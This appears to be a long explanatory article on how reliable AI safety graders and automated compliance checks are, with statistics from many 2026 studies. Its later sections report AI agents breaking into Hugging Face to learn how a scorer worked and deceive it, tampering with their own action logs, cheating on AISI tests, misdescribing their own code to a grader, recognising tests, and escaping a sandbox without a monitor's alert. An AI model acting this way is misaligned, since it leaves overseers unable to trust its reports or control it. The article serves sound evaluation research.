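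Other graders produce scores, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as unsafe. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily people could get leading models to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Three graders, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response from 0 to 1. The first scored how fully the response complied with the harmful request, the second scored how relevant it was, and the third scored how many harmful details it contained from a rubric written for that request. A response counted as a successful attack only if it reached at least 0.75 on each of the first two scores and 0.5 on the third. A response with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.45 would therefore pass as safe, but it would count as a successful attack if the third threshold were 0.4.

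An AI grader can fail to give a usable verdict. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares seven graders on about 35,000 responses in Chinese. One grader, NeMo Guard, produced 625 answers that the researchers couldn't convert into a verdict and left out of its results. A company that counted such answers as "safe" would get a lower failure rate.

Some graders are themselves agents that can open files and inspect what the tested agent did. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use risky add-ons, found that a grader running on Gemini 3 Flash opened none of the evidence in 64.5% of the gradings it completed. It often judged from the rubric and the task description alone, which a dashboard showing only the verdicts would not reveal.

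### Close to a coin toss

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March 2026. The researchers sent harmful requests to four open models, either directly or using one of several attack methods, and obtained human labels for 6,642 of the outputs. The labels ran from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or higher counted as harmful. They tested four graders, all models trained to recognise harmful content.

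On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right half the time, the graders' accuracies included 51%, 54% and 59%. Changing the threshold for labeling an output harmful didn't help much. For one of the tested models, the grader JailJudge gave a randomly chosen harmful output a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where chance is 50%.

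Earlier tests found that such graders agreed closely with people. The researchers attribute this to those tests using outputs unlike the ones that attacks produce. An attack can distort a model's writing, each model has its own style, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than explicit violence. These factors also interact. When the researchers simply asked for something harmful, the HarmBench grader correctly judged 45% of one model's outputs and 58% of another's.

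False alarms can make an attack look much more effective than it is. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs, and an attacker generates 100 harmless outputs for each request. If the errors are independent, the chance that the grader flags at least one is over 99%, and one flag is enough to count as a successful attack under the usual scoring rule. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers allowed for false alarms.

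The result has two important limits. The graders and the tested models are fairly old open models, and one of the graders is built on Llama 2, from 2023. People also labelled only the outputs that a first grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged, and they judged 1,437 of those 6,642 (22%) to be harmful. Nobody labelled the outputs StrongREJECT had passed, so we don't know how many harmful ones it missed.

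This selection also made the test harder than most grading. It removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept harmless outputs that had already misled one grader. Suppose a company's grader reads 5,000 outputs, correctly passes 4,000 plain refusals, and judges 55% of the remaining 1,000 correctly. The company could truthfully report 91% accuracy, even though its grader did little better than chance on the outputs that required judgement.

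### Tests that found about 90% agreement

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result with a grader that is also small and open. The paper tests a way to make models that answer spoken questions refuse harmful ones. The grader was a version of Mistral-7B that its developers had trained on human judgements. People labelled 500 outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts or knowing which model had produced each output.

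| | Grader: unsafe | Grader: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| People: safe | 43 | 271 | 314 |

The grader matched human judgments on 454 of the 500 outputs, or 90.8%. It missed only 3 unsafe outputs but raised 43 false alarms. In all 43, the model had refused, then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a legitimate alternative. The grader seems to have flagged these responses because of their topic. Because the false alarms are so consistent, they are at least easy to describe to whoever revises the grader.

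Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the *SARSteer* check, people labeled 62.8% of outputs safe and the AI grader labeled 54.8% safe. If their labels were unrelated, they would still match on 51.2% of outputs (0.628 × 0.548 + 0.372 × 0.452). They matched on 90.8%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or 0.81.

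Newer graders have done about as well or better, mostly on less hostile material. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how AI systems in physical settings understand risk, GPT-5 reached kappas of 0.87 and 0.86 against the consensus of two experts. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched 269 of 300 human safety verdicts on everyday conversations. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), which covers conversations with AI companions, Claude Sonnet 5 had a kappa of 0.95, compared with 0.78 for the much older GPT-4o. These results are good, but none of the three samples consisted only of outputs another grader had already flagged.

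People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any grader can score. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people labelled each of 90 responses and agreed on 88.9% of them. The grader agreed with the individual labellers 86.7% of the time. On that small sample, replacing one labeller with the grader would have made little difference to the agreement rate.

The way researchers settle disagreements can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses, then re-examined the 84 where the graders disagreed with the human label. The reviewers, who didn't know which labels came from whom, changed 18 of the human labels, which raised agreement from 86% to 89%. These corrections are probably right. But reviewing only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate and never lower it, because nobody rechecks the cases where the person and the grader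 made the same mistake.

### What an agreement rate hides

The graders used by Timm and colleagues and the one used by Lin and colleagues have almost the same agreement rate but tend to make opposite errors. Timm's graders missed 58 of 246 successful attacks (23.6%) and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the other attempts. Lin's grader missed 1.6% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 13.7% of the others. A bank that wants to be sure no customer's account number leaks should prefer Lin's grader, while a researcher who wants to avoid wrongly accusing a developer of weak safeguards might prefer Timm's.

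Agreement is even less informative when most outputs are safe. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, a grader that passed everything would have been right about 80% of the time. Five of the seven graders had accuracies between 81% and 84%, though one of those figures depends on how the researchers counted "disputed" verdicts. Two of the five, WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, had accuracies less than one percentage point apart, but WildGuard caught 23% of the unsafe responses and YuFeng-XGuard caught 64%. The reference answers came partly from other AI models, with people checking a sample, so some of the graders' apparent errors may be mistakes in those answers. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points between two graders scored against the same answers.

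*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) is a large test in which experts judged whether chatbots' answers were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Four models then graded the clear-cut answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts on 89% of them. Fanar, a Qatari model, has a safety filter that blocked it from grading about a third of the answers, disproportionately those that violated the declaration. It agreed with the experts on 85% of the rest but missed almost three quarters of the violations among them. Counting blocked answers as misses, Fanar caught only 110 of 1,098 violations.

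The table compares these results. For *UDHRBench*, "unsafe" means inconsistent with human rights, and its figures come from the version of the test whose prompt mentioned principles from the declaration.

| Test | Grader | Agreement | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 90.8% | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| Timm and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, three graders | 89.0% | 23.6% | 2.3% |
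| Raad and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Raad and colleagues | Fanar, excluding refusals | 85.1% | 74.3% | 0.9% |
| *Who Judges the Judges?* | WildGuard | 82.1% | 76.9% | 3.1% |
| *Who Judges the Judges?* | YuFeng-XGuard | 82.7% | 36.5% | 12.4% |

An AI grader can also agree with humans on most replies and still raise many false flags. Al-Tawaha and colleagues checked 855 replies from assistants that had no access to memory. The grader agreed with a human annotator on 95.4% of them, but 35 of the 114 replies it flagged, almost a third, were safe.

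A grader can agree with human labels on most cases and still fail to detect risk. In a very small pilot reported in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a grader matched the human safety labels on 72.2% of cases but found none of the 11 risky ones. Always answering "no risk" would have scored 79.6%. A company using this grader could truthfully report "over 70% agreement with human review" without revealing that it missed every risky case. One person both wrote the test items and labeled them, so the result is weak evidence about graders in general.

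*Who Judges the Judges?* recommends reporting at least five things about any grader: the share of unsafe responses it caught, its false alarm rate, its precision, how disputed verdicts were treated, and the share of its answers that software could turn into a verdict. A maturity framework could require the same information. The Weights & Biases rubric makes AI graders a mark of its fourth level, so a company would get the same credit for using Fanar as for using GPT-4o-mini.

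### Bad advice is harder to judge than violence

A single pair of error rates can also mislead if a grader judges some harms much more accurately than others. Timm and colleagues found that their graders missed 11% of successful attacks involving cybersecurity but 33% of those involving biology. *Who Judges the Judges?* tested 21 ways of disguising a harmful request. For one of these disguises, no grader caught more than 14% of the unsafe responses, although several graders did far better on other disguises.

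In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) looked at harms that banks and public agencies are more likely to worry about. They collected 300 questions that asked either for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for decisions about people, and 56 questions about violence, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o-mini answered them all. Six graders then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it gave enough warnings.

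The researchers translated the questions and responses into five other languages and checked whether each grader's verdicts stayed the same. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The table gives the safety results for two of the graders.

| Grader | Type of question | Same verdict across languages | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Regulated advice and decisions | 98.8% | 0.29 |
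| Gemma 3 27B | Violence and similar | 95.5% | 0.75 |
| Command A | Regulated advice and decisions | 98.7% | 0.09 |
| Command A | Violence and similar | 94.6% | 0.37 |

Both graders look more consistent on advice, but only before correcting for chance. They called nearly all the advice safe, so their verdicts in different languages matched almost automatically. On the few responses that a grader flagged as a problem, translating the text often changed the verdict. Chance-corrected scores become unstable when one answer is this common, so the exact values of alpha for advice deserve little weight, though more than the raw percentages.

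The graders also applied different rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, and its stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other five mostly rated it safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their study can't show which graders were right, and a bank's compliance officer might well agree with Haiku's ratings. The bank can reduce this kind of disagreement fairly easily by deciding whether its chatbot may recommend a particular loan and writing the answer into the rubric.

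Raad and colleagues found something similar with 711 answers that the experts had rated only partly consistent with human rights. When the graders had to label each answer as either a violation or acceptable, GPT-4o-mini labelled 62% as violations, while Fanar labelled 91% as acceptable. Adding worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap between the graders but didn't change their order from strictest to most lenient. A company that switched from GPT-4o-mini to Fanar could therefore report a big improvement on borderline answers without changing its chatbot.

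### Correcting the measured rate

If a company knows how often its grader is wrong, it can correct the grader's totals using sensitivity and specificity. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe outputs that the grader flags, or one minus the miss rate. *Specificity* is the share of safe outputs that it passes, or one minus the false alarm rate.

The outputs that a grader flags are a mixture of unsafe ones that it caught and safe ones that it flagged by mistake:

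flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the check by Lin and colleagues, the grader flagged 226 of the 500 outputs, or 45.2%. It flagged 183 of the 186 outputs that people judged unsafe (a sensitivity of 98.4%) and passed 271 of the 314 that people judged safe (a specificity of 86.3%). The formula gives (0.452 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1), or 37.2%, which must match the share that people judged unsafe because the error rates come from the same 500 outputs. The correction becomes useful when someone applies those rates to thousands of new outputs that no person has read.

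The formula's estimate can be wrong for three reasons. The first is that a small labelled sample gives only rough error rates for the grader. Suppose the same grader flags 20% of a new batch. The formula puts the true rate at about 7%. But 314 safe outputs are too few to measure the specificity precisely, and plausible values between 82% and 90% give a true rate between about 3% and 11%.

A weak grader makes this much worse. A grader that is right 54% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.08. The formula subtracts 1 from that sum and divides by the result, 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the corrected estimate by more than 12 points, and correction can recover little information from a grader this close to guessing.

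The most serious problem is that the grader's error rates change when the outputs do. All the false alarms that Lin and colleagues found were refusals with explanations. Suppose a new model refuses in one short sentence, and the grader's false alarm rate falls from 13.7% to 2% as a result. If 10% of the new model's outputs are unsafe, the grader would flag 11.6% of them. With the old error rates, the formula would estimate that about −2% of the outputs are unsafe. Since a negative rate is impossible, the company would at least know that something had changed.

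Figures from Al-Tawaha and colleagues show that a wrong answer can also look reasonable. They had the same grader judge 855 pairs of replies, one written with memory and one without, and a person checked them all.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the grader flagged | 114 of 855 (13.3%) | 287 of 855 (33.6%) |
| Replies the annotator judged unsafe | 83 of 855 (9.7%) | 177 of 855 (20.7%) |
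| Sensitivity | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| False alarm rate | 4.5% | 16.5% |

If a company validated the grader on assistants without memory and then switched memory on, it would use the old error rates to correct the share of replies flagged as unsafe from 33.6% to 32.0%, when 20.7% were actually unsafe. It would also overestimate memory's effect, because the flagged share rose by 20 percentage points while the share that was actually unsafe rose by 11.

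The grader's mistakes suggest why. It often flagged normal office work as a violation. Sometimes it flagged an assistant for leaking information that wasn't in the reply, or treated a student's own records as somebody else's. Extra material from memory gives a grader more names and facts to confuse. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors don't depend on how much an assistant has stored, and so can't explain why violations increased as memory grew. That may be right, but the comparison between assistants with and without memory needs the human labels.

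*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy for small samples. The method combines a few outputs labelled by people with many more that only the grader has judged. It finds the true rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that together best explain all the data, considering only error rates within a plausible range set by the human labels. If people find 10 unsafe outputs and the grader caught 8 of them, the method restricts sensitivity to between about 60% and 88%. If the grader caught 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 75% to 84%.

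The limits stop a few unrepresentative labels from producing an absurd estimate. In the researchers' tests, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that estimated error rates separately for outputs on which the grader was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. But the method assumes that both sets of outputs come from the same model. If a bank labels replies from last year's chatbot, the limits may be wrong for this year's. The bank would have to label a new sample whenever it changed the model, the grader's prompt or what the chatbot could see. Even then, the estimate would be too low if the model behaved better whenever it recognised a test.

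### Errors that graders share

Companies sometimes use several graders and take a majority vote. If three graders each miss 20% of unsafe outputs independently, the majority misses only about 10%, but if all three miss the same outputs, the majority still misses 20%.

The graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shared many of their errors. The researchers checked how accurately a grader judged outputs that the other three had all misjudged. If the errors had been independent, its accuracy on those outputs would have been about the same as its overall accuracy. Instead, one grader's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, and another's fell from 59% to 30%. On some kinds of request, the graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. A company that sends outputs to a human reviewer only when its graders disagree would rarely catch those errors.

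A grader can also share errors with the model it grades. Suppose a bank builds its chatbot and its grader on the same language model, and that model rates a loan as acceptable even when repayments take half of a customer's income. The chatbot will recommend such loans and the grader may approve them. This can happen even if the grader doesn't favour the model's own writing, though such a bias would make the problem worse.

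*CompanionSafe* contains a small example. People judged 6 of about 130 conversations by Gemini 3.8 Flash to be unsafe. The published rates and kappas make it possible to work out roughly what each grader did with them:

| Grader | Conversations flagged | Of the 6 unsafe ones, caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 1 |

Gemini missed four of its own six unsafe conversations, as one would expect if a model shares its grader's blind spots. But GPT-4o, from a different company, missed five, and six conversations are far too few to distinguish a blind spot from chance. GPT-4o flagged almost the right number of conversations, but nearly all of them were the wrong ones, so a nearly correct total doesn't show that a grader is judging conversations correctly.

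Larger tests don't show a strong effect. In *UDHRBench*, Raad and colleagues had models grade answers from their own families and from others. They report that each model scored one to three points lower on a combined measure of accuracy when grading its own family's answers. Their detailed results are less consistent, since GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on ChatGPT's answers than on Gemini's. It also caught about 90% of all violations, including many that ChatGPT had produced. Evidently, a model asked to look for faults can recognise some of those in a closely related model's answers.

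Rankings also seem fairly robust. *EmbodiSafety* rescored five models with graders from two other companies, and no model's score moved by more than 1.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 came first whether the grader was from OpenAI, Google or its own developer, Anthropic. This is more reassuring for someone choosing between models than for a bank that needs to know how many bad loans its chatbot recommends, because three graders can agree on a ranking and all miss the same harm.

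## Whether automated checks can be passed without being safe

All the grader errors described so far were accidents. But a company that needs a certificate has a reason to look for ways to pass a check without becoming safer, and a model trained to get high scores can learn such ways too. A miss rate measured on ordinary cases may then greatly underestimate how often the check misses problems.

### Goodhart's law

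Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities rely on it to control the economy. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, gave *Goodhart's law* its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A chatbot can pass automated checks without being safe, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a chatbot, each of which responds harmfully to 10% of dangerous requests. It tests all 20 on the same 100 requests and releases the version with the fewest harmful replies. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically give about 5 harmful replies, by luck. The company then reports a failure rate of 5% for a chatbot whose real rate is 10%. On a new set of 100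 requests, the same chatbot would give about 10 harmful replies.

A team can easily find a way to pass an automated check without making its system safe, because the check costs almost nothing to run. The team can try hundreds of versions overnight, while 20 expert reviews would take weeks. A fixed check also responds to the same things every time, so a trick that gets one version through will work for the next, whereas a human reviewer may ask different questions on a second visit.

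People are sometimes easier to fool than automated checks, though. Users liked the sycophantic update to GPT-4o because most people enjoy flattery, and that weakness can be exploited as reliably as a flaw in a script. A good explanation can also mislead a reviewer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes skimming some runs in which an automated grader had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The model's account of its work made the flags look like false alarms, but a closer look showed that it had misdescribed its own code.

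A fixed check is hard to game when it measures almost exactly the thing that matters. If a script tests whether a company's private files can be opened from the internet, the easiest way to pass is to block that access. A script that searches a chatbot's replies for 50 forbidden words is easier to game, because the easiest way to pass is to say the same things in other words.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

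In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen admitted the deception and in 2017 pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the US.

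The laboratory's instruments correctly measured what came out of the exhaust during the test, so a more accurate sensor would have recorded the same misleading pass. Validating the test might not have exposed the problem either. If inspectors had tested 50 cars known to be dirty, they might have found a miss rate close to zero, provided none of the cars had software that recognised the test. A measured miss rate is therefore little evidence about deliberate evasion unless the known cases include some designed to evade the check.

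Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy a year earlier, after years of official tests had missed it. They fitted portable equipment to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both exceeded the limit many times over.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells AI-powered compliance software. It helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor examines a company's security controls, and show that they followed US health-privacy and EU data-protection law. Unlike Volkswagen, whose cars went through a real test, Delve is accused of supplying paperwork for controls that nobody had properly checked.

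In March 2026 an anonymous author using the name DeepDelver accused Delve of fraud. According to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*, DeepDelver alleged that the company generated identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and outsourced certifications to unaccredited firms overseas. Several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced they were moving to rivals.

Delve disputes the allegations and has attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that the company accused DeepDelver of inventing claims, choosing screenshots selectively and presenting data out of context. Delve also said it had hired a cybersecurity firm and that the evidence suggested a malicious attack rather than a genuine whistleblower. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears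 to have ruled on the allegations.

Identical wording in different reports could come innocently from a shared template. Two companies that both encrypt their databases might well get the same sentence about it. A template would be a much weaker explanation for identical findings, for example if 200 companies of very different sizes all reported that every control had worked all year. An insurer that holds reports on many clients could compare the reports itself.

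If the allegations were true, the main fault would be a lack of independence. People can invent the minutes of a security meeting without automation, and an auditor who signs without looking will accept them either way. Software that reads settings directly from a customer's servers can produce better evidence than a folder of screenshots, as long as an outsider can rerun the check. The danger arises when one firm prepares the evidence, drafts the report and chooses the auditor, while its customer mainly wants to pass quickly. The people who depend on the report, such as the customer's clients, have no part in the arrangement.

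Automation would still have increased the harm. A dishonest consultant can serve perhaps a dozen companies a year when writing reports by hand, but hundreds with a template. Inc. points out that Delve's customers may have unwittingly shown fraudulent credentials to businesses and government agencies. Such a customer could also have filled in a maturity questionnaire honestly and earned points for controls it didn't have.

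### How OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer

The pressure to pass can also come from a model's training. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. An agent proves it has broken into a target by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data stored there. Some tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's developers hadn't intended.

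*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and around 700 of the agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

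Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive for the break-in seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find details of the scorer at Hugging Face so that they could deceive it.

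As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an agent could have submitted the flag and received full marks for a task that nobody can do. ExploitGym measures hacking ability, so a false pass would have made the model look more capable than it was. In a test of whether a model obeys restrictions, the same error would make a dangerous model look safe.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the alterations they noticed were small trials, though they couldn't rule out that they had missed better-hidden ones. Many maturity frameworks accept logs as evidence, but a log is good evidence about an agent only if the agent can't change it.

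OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI found that the worst behaviour came from agents that had a lot of time to work on a task that may have been impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the hardest 22%.

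Models from developers other than OpenAI also cheat on tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models rarely admitted to cheating in tests of hacking ability run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). One model, given a task that was unsolvable because it was misconfigured, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI counted cheating attempts with an automated monitor. It estimated how often the monitor missed cheating by checking it against cases that people had identified, and it reported its totals as lower bounds. A company that claims credit for an automated check could report its results in the same way.

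### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

A model can pass an automated test without attacking the scorer if it has already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and software then runs them to decide whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

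Its main reason was *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data. The benchmark's problems came from public code, which developers also use to train models. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, and the model recalled the setting in its reasoning.

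OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features the description didn't mention. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, and OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training.

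OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Human reviewers found that in 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

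Both benchmarks measure programming ability, but a safety test can fail in the same way. If a company publishes 400 dangerous requests and the right responses to them, later models may learn to refuse those 400 and still answer similar ones. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a CI gate that uses the 400 requests would show steady improvement.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can work out that it is being tested even when the questions are secret, which is called *evaluation awareness*. AISI published a figure on this in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of its runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports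 that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

The 96% figure shows that the idea of a test came up almost every time. This gives the model an opportunity to behave differently but doesn't show that it did. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as usual, whether or not it concludes that it is in one.

When behaviour does change, the effect on a score can be large. In the simplest case, a model behaves safely in every test it recognises and normally in the rest:

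measured unsafe rate = real unsafe rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model does something unsafe in 10% of real tasks but behaves safely in the 80% of tests it recognises as tests, its measured rate is 2%. A CI gate that blocks anything above 3% would let the model through. Adding 10,000 test cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

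peralice found a change of roughly this size in a small experiment. The author gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model took it in 34% of runs. After the author added a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

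However, recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests put warnings, restrictions or obstacles in an agent's way during a long task. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured greatly raised its success rate if the description was correct and greatly lowered it if the description was wrong.

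These results are more consistent than they first appear. The line in peralice's experiment revealed both that there was a test and, broadly, what it measured. Hsu and Arnesen found that information about what a test measures matters. A model that misidentifies a test of caution as a test of speed may ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work. A safety score can therefore be too high or too low, so a company can't correct it by assuming that the real rate is somewhat worse.

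A company also can't count on live monitoring to catch everything its tests miss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one experiment, researchers had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 gives the results for the least protected sandbox. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to leave, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alert, or about 16% of all runs. Fewer than 15% of attempts by models that AISI had tested earlier succeeded without an alert.

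The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But a company that had validated it on last year's model would have reported too low a miss rate for the new model, even though the monitor had not changed.

### Three remedies and their costs

An evaluator can hide or change the tests, compare the results with real use, or bring in independent assessors. They protect against different things.

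| | Model has seen the answers | Model recognises the test | Company invents evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or changing tests | Strong protection while the tests stay secret | Weak, since a secret test can still look like a test | None |
| Comparison with real use | Strong | Strong | Only if outsiders can examine the data |
| Independent assessors | Depends on the tests they use | Depends on the tests they use | Strong, if they collect their own evidence |

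**Hidden and changing tests** take skilled labour. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems. If each review took half an hour, the 5,097 reviews would amount to more than a year's full-time work for one person. The benchmark lasted 18 months. To audit its successor, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, an approach it calls "resource-intensive". AI agents can do some of the checking. In the later audit, agents and a supervising researcher found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249.

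Changing the test also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a bank replaces all its test cases and its chatbot's pass rate rises from 90% to 94%, the chatbot may have improved or the new cases may be easier. The bank can find out by running the old version of the chatbot on the new cases, if it has kept that version.

Evaluators can easily add a few tasks that nobody can solve honestly, so that any pass means the scorer is faulty, an answer leaked or the agent cheated. OpenAI discovered contamination this way when GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible problems. But impossible tasks also preceded the attack on Hugging Face and the attempt to reach AISI's systems, so evaluators should use them only where an agent can't do damage.

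One remedy is **comparing test results with real use**, which is how Volkswagen was caught. A company can count how often its model does something unsafe in tests and in similar real situations, then report the difference. OpenAI has begun tracking this gap, according to Hsu and Arnesen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, because each has limits.

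If developers wait for real use to reveal a harm, some people will be harmed first. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a way to get some of the evidence earlier. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes details that identify the users, and has the new model continue from the opening of each one. Because the material is real, it contains fewer signs that the model is being tested. But the conversations were with an older model, and people may use the new one differently. Rare harms also take many conversations to detect. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a developer has to replay and grade about 10,000 to see it ten times.

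Because user conversations are private, outside evaluators generally can't see this evidence, as OpenAI acknowledges. An insurer would have to trust the developer's own summary, which again would not be independent evidence.

Real incidents can also improve the tests. After a new model misbehaved during long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of it and built tests from the failures. It reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is a developer's account of its own product, but it is a counterexample to the fatalistic reading of Goodhart's law, that any measure becomes unreliable once it is a target. Aiming at a measure can work when the measure closely resembles the situations that matter.

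Independent assessors need time, access and money. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR took no payment. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. A start-up with one chatbot would need a far smaller assessment, but few start-ups could pay for one on this scale.

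OpenAI also kept considerable control. It set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators couldn't run new experiments on the main model involved. The investigators say they stand by their conclusions, but that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls. Even a careful, unpaid assessor depends on the company's goodwill to be invited again.

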